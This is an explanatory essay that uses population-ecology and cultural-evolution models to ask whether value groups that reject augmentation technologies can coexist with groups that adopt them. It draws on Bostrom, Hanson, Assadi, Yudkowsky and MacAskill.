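# Coexistence or Displacement: What Becomes of Human Groups with Different Values after Advanced Augmentation

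## The question and the possible outcomes

People differ in what they value, and technologies already in use or under development could greatly increase what some of them can do. Groups with different values might then keep living side by side, or some might displace the others. The question of which would happen involves economics, demography and moral philosophy, and writers have discussed it in roughly its present form since the late 1990s.

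Two hypothetical communities of 10,000 people each live in the same country. The augmenters take up every technology that makes them and their children more capable, and they want to grow and to settle new places. The abstainers decline all of these technologies. They want to farm, worship and bring up children much as their grandparents did, and they wish their neighbours no harm. After ten generations, or about 250 years, how many people does each community have, how much land and income, and how much say over the laws that bind both?

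Differences that look harmless within one lifetime can decide the outcome. If every couple among the abstainers raises two children who stay, their number never changes. If every couple among the augmenters raises three, the augmenters grow by half in each generation and end with about 577,000 people. The abstainers' 10,000 are then 1.7 per cent of the total, although nobody has died early or lost any land. If couples in both communities instead raise two children, but one abstainer child in five joins the augmenters in every generation, the abstainers end with fewer than 1,100 members. The rates in both examples are invented for illustration. Carl Shulman described a starker version on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), in which two civilisations spread through space, one wanting to create good lives and the other wanting only to expand.

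A **value group** is a set of people who share aims and norms and pass them on by descent, teaching or design. It can be a church or a nation, but not a set of people who merely happen to have the same opinion. **Augmentation** is any technology that greatly raises what a person or group can do, including AI that acts for them, genetic selection, brain interfaces and uploading (running a copy of a person's brain as software). **Displacement** happens when a group's share of people, resources or influence falls towards zero. **Coexistence** is a lasting state in which several value groups each keep a share large enough to live by their values.

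Groups can coexist in this sense even if their shares of the population are unequal or changing. The abstainers at 1.7 per cent may still coexist with the augmenters, provided that 10,000 people are enough to keep their schools and farms running and that the other 98 per cent leave them alone. Much of the disagreement about the future of such groups is about whether the majority would leave them alone.

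### Four routes and three shares

A group can lose its share through slower growth, conversion, dispossession or killing. With slower growth, other groups gain people or wealth faster, without anyone taking anything from anyone else. In conversion, members, or more often their children, adopt another group's values, so the group shrinks even though its people survive. The opposite of conversion is **retention**, the fraction of a group's children who stay in it as adults. Dispossession takes away the land, property or legal standing that members need to live as they wish.

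A group's values can directly affect how fast it grows. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards large families as a sign of divine blessing. He cites a 1953 study that found the average Hutterite woman had nine children. A group with such norms grows faster than its neighbours without any technological advantage. Augmentation is therefore only one of the factors that can change the relative size of groups, and it need not always favour those who augment.

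In practice, the routes lead into one another. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Centre for the Governance of AI) describes how farmers replaced hunter-gatherers over most of the earth. Farming produced more food per area of land, so farming societies grew larger and, because of their numbers, tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to "migrate, die, or adopt agriculture". On this account, which Assadi offers as a plausible reading of the archaeology, farmers first outgrew foragers, then became strong enough to displace them through dispossession, killing and conversion. A group that feels safe because its rivals are only growing faster may therefore be mistaken.

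It also matters whether a group loses its share of population, resources or influence. Population is the easiest to measure. Resources are land, wealth and income. Influence is the ability to shape or refuse decisions that bind everyone, and it is the hardest to measure.

A group can keep all its people and still lose most of its relative wealth and influence. Suppose both communities stay at 10,000 people for the whole 250 years, while income per head grows by 1 per cent a year among the abstainers and 3 per cent among the augmenters. The abstainers end up twelve times as rich as their ancestors, but their share of the two communities' joint income falls from a half to about 0.7 per cent. If money buys land, lawyers and votes, the augmenters then set the terms on which the abstainers live.

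The industrial revolution is a milder case on a larger scale. It took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, by Assadi's figures, and from the political margins to a leading diplomatic and military position. This did not require other countries to lose inhabitants. He adds that a similar acceleration could take one nation from about 15 per cent, roughly where China and the United States each stand, to something like 95 per cent. Most of humanity would then live in countries that together produced about 5 per cent of world output.

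Influence does not depend on income alone, though. Assadi observes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political weight, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. A poor group with a credible means of defence can keep more influence than its wealth alone would give it. A fall to 0.7 per cent of joint income would therefore be ruinous or tolerable for the abstainers depending on the legal and military setting.

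### Augmentation in 2026

Three of the technologies named above exist in some form. AI agents that work through long tasks for a user, such as writing and testing software, are ordinary commercial products. In embryo screening by polygenic score, a laboratory reads the DNA of embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate each trait, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Companies such as Herasight and Nucleus Genomics sell estimates of IQ and disease risk for up to $50,000 on top of the cost of IVF, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). The companies claim hundreds of clients and between dozens and hundreds of births. In March 2026, China's regulator approved an implanted brain interface called NEO, a coin-sized device that lets people with injuries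 to the spinal cord in the neck work a robotic glove. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes it as the first invasive device for restoring movement to reach routine clinical use outside a trial. In July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved implant. The American company Neuralink, which has worked with just over 30 participants, announced in November that it had permission for its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application for approval. Its implant remains investigational, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

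Little of this yet amounts to augmentation in the full sense. The implants restore part of an ability lost to illness or injury and offer healthy people nothing. The case for embryo screening is weak so far. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening outside research, since the scores account for only a small part of the variation in who falls ill (summarised in ASRM, 2025). Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public that the doubts are greater still for a trait like IQ. The companies reply that they have validated their estimates carefully. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's own model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but cautions that a projection does not prove a benefit.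 AI agents come closest to the definition, because one person can direct the work of many at once.

Money, law and ancestry determine who takes up these technologies first, and these early users do not clearly form value groups. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that the customers for embryo screening are mostly wealthy and that many work in Silicon Valley. Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* notes that screening for polygenic traits is illegal in many jurisdictions, including Britain. The scores also work poorly for people whose ancestry is missing from the training data, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. A value group whose members are poor, live where screening is illegal, or have ancestry missing from the data could therefore fall behind without choosing to abstain, unlike the abstainers in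 the opening case.

The technologies that would widen the gap most remain hypothetical. Some futurists imagine combining embryo screening with gene editing, artificial wombs, and eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory. Work on lab-grown eggs and artificial wombs is at an early stage. Uploading is further off. Bostrom describes it as freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices and rebuilding the network of neurons on a powerful computer, and no one has done this with a human being. Uploading would remove the slowest step in population growth, because an upload could copy itself at once and the copy would need no childhood. Bostrom therefore puts the possible doubling time of such a population at days or less. At one doubling a day, the augmenters could build in under a week a lead that would take ten generations by ordinary birth.

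### Where the question comes from

The modern debate began with the question of how extraterrestrial civilisations would behave. In the 1980s some astronomers argued that advanced civilisations would be peaceful. Michael Papagiannis expected only those that gave up endless material growth to survive natural selection, and Carl Sagan and William Newman held that aggressive ones would destroy themselves, leaving the galaxy to societies able to live with others. Other writers thought that life expands into every niche it can reach. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, objected that both views rested on intuition about how societies behave. He proposed a formal model in which colonists' values vary or can change and each colony acts on its own, so that over a long enough time selection determines which behaviour prevails at the frontier. **Selection** here means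 that the mix of groups changes because some grow faster than others and pass on what makes them grow faster.

Bostrom applied the question to humanity and its descendants. He described ways in which competition might eliminate everything people care about, contrary to the belief that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it produced minds and cultures. He argued that, if this loss were the default course, only a **singleton**, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it. He wrote that there is no strong reason for or against the assumption on which the loss depends, and he recommended an agnostic stance.

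Assadi calls the general worry an **evolutionary future**, in which competition between actors means that "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The definition is morally neutral, so such a future could turn out well. It excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as parties competing for votes. It also refers to what people would have chosen beforehand. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explained that the inhabitants of almost any future will probably find it reasonable, because societies work better when their members like how things are. Their approval therefore doesn't show that people would have chosen that future in advance.

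A bargained compromise does not count as an evolutionary future either, even if it leaves every party dissatisfied. Assadi treats any course that the dominant actors would have accepted in negotiation as chosen. Suppose the augmenters and the abstainers sign a treaty under which the abstainers keep one valley forever and the augmenters take the rest of the country. Neither side has what it wanted, but they chose the outcome together. Suppose instead that the abstainers sell the valley field by field, because each sale makes sense to the family concerned, and the augmenters give up their leisure year by year, because their competitors have done so. Both groups may then end up with an outcome that neither would have agreed to at the start.

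Displacement and an evolutionary future can therefore each occur without the other. A group that conquers its neighbours and remakes the world to its liking has displaced them, but the resulting future is one that somebody chose. Assadi counts conquest among the ways a world government might come about, and world government is one of three conditions that he thinks could stop competition from determining the future; the others are strong coordination between states and a strong advantage for defenders. Conversely, every value group might survive with its numbers intact while competition slowly changed what all of them did and wanted.

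### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has observed this case, which would require two groups with different values, a large gap in ability caused by augmentation, and enough generations for the outcome to settle. Heavy augmentation hardly exists, so every available kind of evidence lacks at least that part.

Mathematical models can include all the parts, but only by assumption. Hanson defends them on the modest ground that formal theory makes clear which assumptions lead to which conclusions. The sums about the two communities are very simple models. They show that a difference of one child per couple is enough to shrink a group's share from a half to less than 2 per cent in ten generations, but not whether the difference would last that long. Experiments and simulations add behaviour. Researchers can let people or programs compete under fixed rules and repeat the same contest many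 times, which is impossible with real history. But the stakes are small, the time is short, and the researchers write the rules.

The historical record includes examples of all four routes, with real stakes. But the gaps in ability came from crops, ships, guns and immunity to disease, and groups could often copy what had beaten them, which may be harder when the advantage is bred into the other side's children. The record also leaves out much that matters. Early farmers left no memoirs saying they would rather have gone on foraging, as Assadi conceded in the interview for Hear This Idea, so his reading that nobody chose the change has to rest on skeletons, which indicate that early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased. Bostrom also warns that if life on nearly every planet died out before anyone could reflect on it, the few observers who existed would still look back on an unbroken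 record of progress, from which they could learn almost nothing about their prospects.

Demography measures birth rates and retention in living groups. It comes closest to the opening case, since some communities today choose not to use much of modern technology. Its weakness is that it projects trends from one or two generations out to ten. Assadi also suspects that the present is an unusual period. Incomes far above subsistence let people and countries keep habits that would hurt them under harder competition, and technology changes too quickly for any one set of practices to win out before conditions shift again. Present trends may therefore understate the effects of selection in a poorer world where technology changes more slowly.

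Lastly, surveys record what people value and whether they would accept augmentation for themselves or their children, but not what they would do once their neighbours' children had it. Surveys do capture judgement beforehand, as Assadi's definition requires, but only the judgement of people alive now. No survey can include the augmenters' descendants in the tenth generation, who will decide what becomes of the valley and whose values their ancestors may have helped to design.

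## Population models: when one group replaces another and when both persist

The calculations about the augmenters and the abstainers use a family of models that biologists built to study genes, species and customs. Researchers can use these models to calculate how fast a difference in growth rates changes the make-up of a population, and whether a slow-growing group can survive beside a faster one once land and other resources run short.

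Take a population that consists of several groups. Group i has Nᵢ members and grows at the rate gᵢ, and its share xᵢ is Nᵢ divided by the total, N. The total grows at the average rate ḡ, to which each group contributes in proportion to its share. A fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so the share grows at the rate gᵢ − ḡ. Multiplying that rate by the share gives the change in the share per year:

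dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

This is the **replicator equation**. In words, a group's share changes at a speed equal to the share itself times the gap between the group's growth rate and the average. R. A. Fisher had proposed the same form for constant growth rates, and mathematical biologists later let each group's rate depend on the shares of all the groups, as *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) recounts. For two groups the equation becomes:

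dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g₁ − g₂)

Suppose a minority makes up 1 per cent of the population and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the majority grows at 2 per cent. The ratio of minority to majority starts at 1 to 99 and grows at the difference between the two rates, so the minority reaches half the population after ln(99)/0.01 years, or about 460 years. Its share rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year and takes 70 years to reach 2 per cent. Later the change speeds up, and the share goes from 40 to 60 per cent in about 80 years. If the gap between the growth rates is ten percentage points instead of one, the minority reaches half in about 46 years.

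Only the gap between the growth rates matters, not their level. A group growing by 2 per cent a year loses share to one growing by 3 per cent as fast as a group shrinking by 2 per cent loses it to one shrinking by 1 per cent. The starting share matters less than one might expect. With the same one-point gap, a minority that starts at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent needs only another 230 years to reach half. The equation also holds for wealth, and it explains the earlier case in which the abstainers kept all their members but fell to 0.7 per cent of joint income.

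### What selection needs

Selection changes the mix of groups only if the groups differ, if children inherit what makes them differ, and if the difference in growth lasts. The Price equation, which George Price derived in London, combines these conditions:

change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait) + average change from parent to child

Relative fitness is a parent's number of children divided by the population average, and the covariance measures how far fitness and the trait vary together. The last term gives more weight to parents with more children. If every augmenter has a trait value of 1 and every abstainer a value of 0, the average is the augmenters' share of the population. Suppose the two communities start with 10,000 people each, and augmenter couples raise three children while abstainer couples raise two. The augmenters' relative fitness is then 1.2 and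 the abstainers' 0.8, which makes the covariance 0.1. The augmenters' share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation.

If one in five augmenter children joins the abstainers, the last term becomes −0.12, which outweighs the effect of selection. The augmenters' share then falls to 48 per cent, even though they still have 50 per cent more children than the abstainers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, used this reasoning in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) to answer the claim that selection continues wherever several actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their traits. He asked how much selection there would be. Corporations compete, die and sometimes spin off new firms, but much of a firm's character depends on its senior officers, who cannot divide in two. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, whatever happened more than four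 generations ago has no lasting effect. DNA, however, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread, and other genes that depend on it can follow. Even if firms copied themselves as accurately as DNA, he added, they would have had at most ten generations by now.

Very exact copying can also stop selection, by removing variation. Yudkowsky described a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying nanodevices so that any error would scramble the whole text. All the devices would then be alike. He also noted that limited resources alone are not enough to keep selection going. Nanodevices that consumed the whole Earth might remain until the Sun died, with less than one further generation of births. Selection continues only if a large part of the population keeps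 dying and making room for newcomers.

Yudkowsky's list of conditions is demanding because he was asking what it takes to produce complex adaptations, such as an eye. A commenter on the post replied that large changes can come from a single step of selection among types that already exist. If one nanodevice in a large population lacks the circuit that stops it from copying itself, its descendants soon outnumber all the others without evolving anything new. The reply is a stronger objection for value groups than for corporations. Displacement requires only that an existing group keep its advantage, not that a new trait evolve. If some families have three children and the rest have two, the larger families would grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 23 generations. Yudkowsky's point about copying still applies to each of those generations.

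### Competition for limited resources

In the replicator equation with constant growth rates, any lasting gap between the rates, however small, takes the slower group's share towards zero, so the groups cannot coexist indefinitely. But populations cannot keep growing at constant rates. If the population with the 1 per cent minority began with a million people, each group would have 9.7 billion members by the time they were equal in size. Long before that, they would be competing for land, food or energy.

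The standard description of such competition is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let N₁ be the number of augmenters and N₂ the number of abstainers:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

Here r is a group's growth rate when it has plenty of room. K is its carrying capacity, the number of its members that the territory can support if they have it to themselves. The competition coefficient α₂₁ measures how much one more augmenter slows the abstainers' growth, relative to one more abstainer. If α₂₁ is 0.5, two more augmenters slow the abstainers' growth as much as one more abstainer would. If it is zero, the augmenters have no effect on the abstainers' growth.

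The test for whether both groups persist is to add a few members of one group to a territory filled by the other. When the augmenters are at K₁, the few abstainers increase only if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. When the abstainers are at K₂, the few augmenters increase only if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. If each group can grow when it is rare, neither can eliminate the other. *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty* (2015) calls this test the mutual invasibility criterion.

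Suppose the territory can support 100,000 augmenters or 80,000 abstainers, and both competition coefficients are 0.5. A few abstainers in a territory full of augmenters face as much competition as they would from 50,000 of their own people. This is below their capacity of 80,000, so their numbers grow. The populations settle at 80,000 augmenters and 40,000 abstainers. The total is more than either group could reach alone because each uses some resources that the other does not. If the coefficients are 0.9, the competition is equivalent to 90,000 abstainers, which exceeds their capacity, so they die out. The table gives three more cases, with populations in thousands.

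| Competition coefficient (both directions) | Augmenters' capacity | Abstainers' capacity | Augmenters in the end | Abstainers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 80 | 147 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 80 | 295 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 80 | 100 or 0 | 0 or 80 |

In the third case both groups can grow when rare, but the abstainers are left with only 7,000 people, perhaps too few to live as they want to. In the last case each group harms the other more than it harms itself, so neither can grow when rare, and the group with a large enough head start survives.

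The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the test. They affect how quickly the populations settle, but not the sizes at which they settle. While there is empty land, the group that multiplies faster gains share, as in the replicator equation. Once the land is full, the outcome depends on how many people each group can support on what is left, and on how much the two groups want the same things. A community with small families and slow growth may therefore be safe, provided its neighbours make little use of what it lives on.

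The ecologist Peter Chesson turned the test into a comparison of two quantities. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, write it as:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

The niche overlap ρ measures how strongly the groups compete with each other compared with how strongly each competes with itself. The fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ measures the overall advantage of one group over the other. When the two competition coefficients are equal, as in the table, ρ equals that coefficient and the fitness ratio equals K₁/K₂. With capacities of 100 and 80, the ratio is 1.25, and both groups persist if the overlap is below 0.8.

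Differences in niche protect both groups because they make each group's growth depend mainly on its own numbers, while differences in fitness favour one group. The less the groups' niches overlap, the larger the fitness disadvantage the weaker group can survive, from twofold at an overlap of 0.5 to tenfold at 0.1. Making the groups more equal in fitness also helps, but equality alone does not create stability. If two groups are identical as competitors, nothing restores a share that has fallen, and either group can disappear by chance.

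The theory has limits even in ecology. According to *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022), niche overlap in this form applies only to two species and to models like Lotka and Volterra's. The paper also uses the term "competitive advantage" instead of "fitness ratio". Song and colleagues note that with three or more species, the ability of each to grow when rare no longer guarantees that all of them persist, because the arrival of one can cause the loss of another. The same could happen among many groups with different values. The augmenters might coexist with either of two smaller communities alone, but drive one of them out when all three share the territory.

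Human groups also differ from species in that they trade, change their techniques and pass laws about who may use what. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems* nevertheless applies the ecological theory to people who share the salmon fisheries of Cook Inlet in Alaska. The equations show which quantities matter for such groups, but not how large those quantities are.

### When it helps to be rare

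A group's growth rate often depends on how common the group is. Biologists call this **frequency dependence**, and it explains why the same two groups can coexist under some conditions and not under others. In the first case of the table, a few abstainers among 100,000 augmenters grow in number at 37.5 per cent of their maximum rate, while the augmenters have stopped growing. A few augmenters among 80,000 abstainers grow at 60 per cent of theirs. Whichever group is rare grows faster, so both can recover from low numbers. In the second case, only the overlap is different, and the number of abstainers falls when they are rare.

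Rarity can be an advantage in work as well as in access to land. If the abstainers make handmade furniture that some augmenters want, ten joiners may earn a good living where a thousand could not. Frequency dependence can also harm a small community, which may be unable to fill a school, keep a newspaper going or find spouses for all its young people. Each loss then makes the next more likely. A group under both pressures could persist at 10 per cent of the population but collapse at 1 per cent.

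Varying conditions can also protect a species from displacement, and Chesson's work began with this idea. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* explains that in the storage effect, variation across time or space affects competing species differently. A species that can store the gains of its good years may survive the bad ones. Abstainers who depended less on electric power might gain ground during long grid failures and lose it afterwards. The alternation has to be strong enough to affect whether both groups persist. In *Chesson's coexistence theory*, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) review the conditions for the storage effect and warn that ecologists often invoke it without measuring it.

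All these equations treat populations as continuous quantities, but births and deaths happen one at a time. In *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, Badali and Zilman (2020) studied how chance can end a mixture that the equations describe as stable. Species with largely separate niches usually persist together, while strong competition for one niche leads to rapid extinctions. For the abstainers, a balance at 7,000 is therefore less secure than the equations suggest, because a decade of unusually few births or many deaths could end it.

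### Conversion

The models so far assume that children inherit their group from their parents. In 1973 the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models in which people could also acquire a cultural trait from others. They distinguished between vertical transmission (from parents to children) and oblique transmission (from unrelated members of the group), according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024). Later work added horizontal transmission between peers. If transmission is purely vertical, customs spread much as genes do and the replicator equation applies. If people also acquire customs from others, a group can have more births than its rivals and still shrink.

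If nobody joins from outside, a group's size in the next generation is its present size times half the number of children per couple times the share of children it retains. Suppose couples among the abstainers raise four children instead of two, but 60 per cent of the children leave. The group shrinks by a fifth each generation, as in the earlier case of two children per couple and a loss of one in five. With four children per couple, the group needs to keep half of them to maintain its numbers.

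Conversion can also preserve a group with low fertility. Let one group's natural growth exceed the other's by s per year, while a fraction m of its members defect each year:

dx/dt = sx(1 − x) − mx

If the gap in growth rates, s, is larger than the annual rate at which the faster-growing group loses members to the other, m, the faster-growing group's share of the population settles at 1 − m/s. With a gap of two percentage points and an annual loss of half a per cent, that share is 75 per cent. The slower-growing group keeps the remaining quarter indefinitely because people from the larger group keep joining it. If m is larger than s, the faster-growing group disappears despite having more children.

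Even a trait that lowers fertility can therefore spread. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes a model by Fogarty and colleagues in which a trait that reduces fertility but improves survival spreads to the whole population under some modes of transmission. But Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that selection acts on whole packages of traits, so a habit that spreads while the rest of its package fails to reproduce will eventually decline. If the low-fertility group converts everyone, it has no one left to recruit, and its future depends on its own birth rate.

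Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose joint models date from 1978 onwards, added psychology. In biased transmission, as Fogarty and colleagues explain, people do not copy others at random. They may prefer successful people, or they may conform to the majority. A preference for successful people favours whichever group has more wealth and standing, which after augmentation would probably be the augmenters. Conformity favours whichever group is larger. A simple equation illustrates the effect of conformity, although it is not one of Boyd and Richerson's own:

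dx/dt = x(1 − x)[s + b(2x − 1)]

The term b(2x − 1) is the annual effect of conformity, and it is negative for any group with less than half the population. If natural growth gives a group an advantage of one percentage point and b is four points, the group gains share only if it already has more than 37.5 per cent of the population. Below that, conversion to the majority outweighs its higher birth rate, so the minority that took over in 460 years in the first example would lose share from the start.

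Who talks to whom also affects fertility norms. Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) describes an argument by Newson and colleagues that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage others. In a community where most contacts are with kin, this weak bias, together with natural selection, can keep families large. Migration, schooling and outside work add contacts who are not kin and weaken this effect. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* refers to models in which rapid cultural change increases learning from people other than parents and so keeps fertility low. Augmentation would change the surrounding culture quickly, so children in communities that have refused it could learn more from people other than their parents and be drawn away.

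How well parents pass on their values today depends greatly on the value. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, surveyed 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia and about 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. The correlation between parents and students was 0.59 for religiosity, 0.31 for politics and 0.10 for interest in music. Between friends and students it was 0.41 for religiosity and 0.24 for politics. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* cites a heritability estimate of about 0.10 for life goals. It also describes a study in which the average values of a randomly chosen, unrelated man, woman and child predicted a person's values as well as their mother's did.

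If the resemblance of 0.59 in religiosity multiplied down the generations, 12 per cent would remain after four, compared with less than 1 per cent for politics. This applies Yudkowsky's argument about corporations to families. But religiosity seems to last longer than the multiplication implies. In the families that included grandparents, Tamariz and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 between grandparents and parents and 0.63 between parents and students. Multiplied, these give about 0.34 between grandparents and students, but the actual correlation was 0.43. Shared churches, schools or neighbourhoods may explain the difference. These correlations also include the effects of genes and of people choosing friends who resemble them, and the students were volunteers at one university. The results suggest that a religious community is a better candidate for a lasting value group than a political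 party, but they do not measure retention rates.

### What augmentation changes

Augmentation could alter most of the quantities in these equations, and not always in the augmenters' favour. The clearest effect is on growth. Wealth, better health or artificial wombs might allow larger families, but augmenters who put careers before children might have smaller ones. Longer life adds to growth without more births. A community whose births and deaths each equal 1 per cent of its population a year stays the same size. If its members stopped dying, it would grow by 1 per cent a year and gain on a neighbour of constant size as fast as the minority in the first example gained on its majority.

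Shorter generations change a group's growth rate only when each generation is larger or smaller than the last. If couples in two communities all raise three children, but one community has them at 25 on average and the other at 30, the younger parents' community grows faster by 0.27 percentage points a year. At that rate it would need 1,700 years to go from 1 per cent of the combined population to half. If couples raise only two children, the parents' age makes no difference to growth, and if they raise fewer, the community with younger parents shrinks faster. If uploads doubled once a day, as imagined earlier, 10,000 of them would become 10 billion in twenty days. They would run out of computers and power before then, and from that point their number would depend on carrying capacity.

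Augmentation would probably have its largest effect on carrying capacity, because AI and automation can raise how much a group produces year after year. Suppose the abstainers' capacity stays at 80,000 and the augmenters' grows from 100,000 by 3 per cent a year. With competition coefficients of 0.5, it takes 16 years for the augmenters' capacity to grow too large for the abstainers to persist. With coefficients of 0.1, it takes 70 years. Separate niches therefore only delay displacement if one group's claims on shared resources keep growing.

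The result depends on where the growth comes from. The product α₂₁K₁ in the test is the augmenters' total claim on the resources the abstainers live on. This product rises if the augmenters become richer by buying farmland, but it need not change if they do so by building solar farms in the desert, because their capacity K₁ rises while α₂₁ falls. A fixed limit on the augmenters' use of one valley would therefore protect the abstainers better than a limit on the augmenters' growth in general.

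Throughout history, values have been inherited with low fidelity, for reasons that new technology might remove. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that people die, cannot precisely determine their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that will reliably represent their goals after their death. He describes four ways around these limits, all of which assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

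The most immediate of them for a whole society is an institution run by AGI. Its founders would write a constitution, align an AGI with it and give that AGI the power to enforce it. They would store copies of the AGI in several places and later reload the original to check whether its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in person. One country could set up such an institution alone, and two could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way.

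Long life would also preserve values, because the people who first held them would still be around. Digital people do not age, and an AI could imitate someone closely enough to take their place. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Parents or rulers could also preserve their values by choosing the preferences of the AI systems they create and, with enough knowledge, those of biological children. MacAskill expects a dictatorship with citizens designed this way would hardly need surveillance, because they would sincerely approve of it.

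Lastly, people might modify themselves. A religious believer could choose to make their certainty unshakable by any evidence, and to make themselves want to keep it. MacAskill thinks social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make their dislike of disreputable views permanent.

These technologies could bring about **value lock-in**, an event that confines the values held by powerful actors to a much smaller set than before. MacAskill thinks such events are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, though he is not confident they will happen. He argues from what technology might allow, and the first mechanism he describes requires AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers give it. He answers the objection that no regime has ever lasted by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles.

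In the population models, these technologies raise retention towards 100 per cent for the groups that use them. That can displace another group even when birth rates are equal. If couples in both communities raise two children and one child in five crosses over in each direction, the flows balance and both communities stay at 10,000. If the augmenters then design children who never leave, while the abstainers still rely on schools and sermons, the abstainers still lose a fifth of their children in each generation but gain none in return. Fixed values also prevent a group from copying a rival's success. A group that had made its members permanently averse to something useful would keep its values but might lose its share of the population.

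Exact copying of values removes the variation within a group on which selection works, like the encrypted instructions in Yudkowsky's example. But it also makes every advantage one group has over another cumulative, because no children switch to the other group. If both communities locked in their values, neither would lose members to conversion, and their shares of the population would depend on births, capacity and the resources both need.

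Augmentation could increase or decrease that overlap. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* sets out the ecologist Robert MacArthur's consumer-resource model, in which the competition between two species depends on how much each gains from every resource and how much the other depletes it. Suppose both communities live on farmland and electric power. The abstainers get 90 per cent of their living from the land and 10 per cent from power, and the proportions are reversed for the augmenters. If the communities are otherwise equal, their niche overlap is 0.22, and either could survive a disadvantage of more than four to one.

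If the augmenters then draw equally on both resources, the overlap rises to 0.78 and the fitness ratio rises from 1 to 1.28, the highest ratio the abstainers can survive at that overlap. Although the augmenters have become no more productive, any further advantage would now eliminate the abstainers. The overlap and the fitness ratio change together because both depend on what the groups consume. Song and colleagues found that such interdependence is almost universal in models of this kind, and that a change that seems to favour coexistence can work against it.

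The present separation between groups is therefore weak evidence that they will stay separate. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems* distinguishes the niche a species currently occupies from the full range of conditions in which it could live. The augmenters may leave the farmland alone only because they have no use for it yet.

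## Which values competition favours

The population models show how a faster-growing group gains share, but their equations are the same whether the augmenters are devout, greedy or kind. Bostrom and Hanson fear that the fastest-growing groups will be those that want nothing except growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that people with almost any long-term aim have reason to grow first and pursue the aim later, so competition rewards patience rather than selfishness.

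### Bostrom's two scenarios

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists have learned to separate the arithmetic module from a mind and connect it to other minds. An upload that can rent the best arithmetic module whenever it has accounts to do no longer needs its own. Modules built to a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so minds become more alike. Uploads go on to rent language modules, and eventually executive modules that read a client's goals and make its decisions. Some uploads may enjoy doing these things themselves, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads gradually outcompete them.

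Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only single modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of them conscious. Such a society would have great wealth but nobody to benefit from it. Bostrom objects to a world without consciousness, not to minds that run on silicon. The scenario assumes that modules from different minds can work well together. If an arithmetic module worked well only with the language module it had developed alongside, whole minds would remain the most efficient units. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to expect it, because human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

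In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, everyone stays conscious. People today joke, dance, play games, fall in love and read philosophy for the sake of it. The inclination to do these things helped their ancestors survive but may not help their descendants. The most successful workers of the future may be those who work without a break on repetitive tasks that improve some measure of output by a tiny amount.

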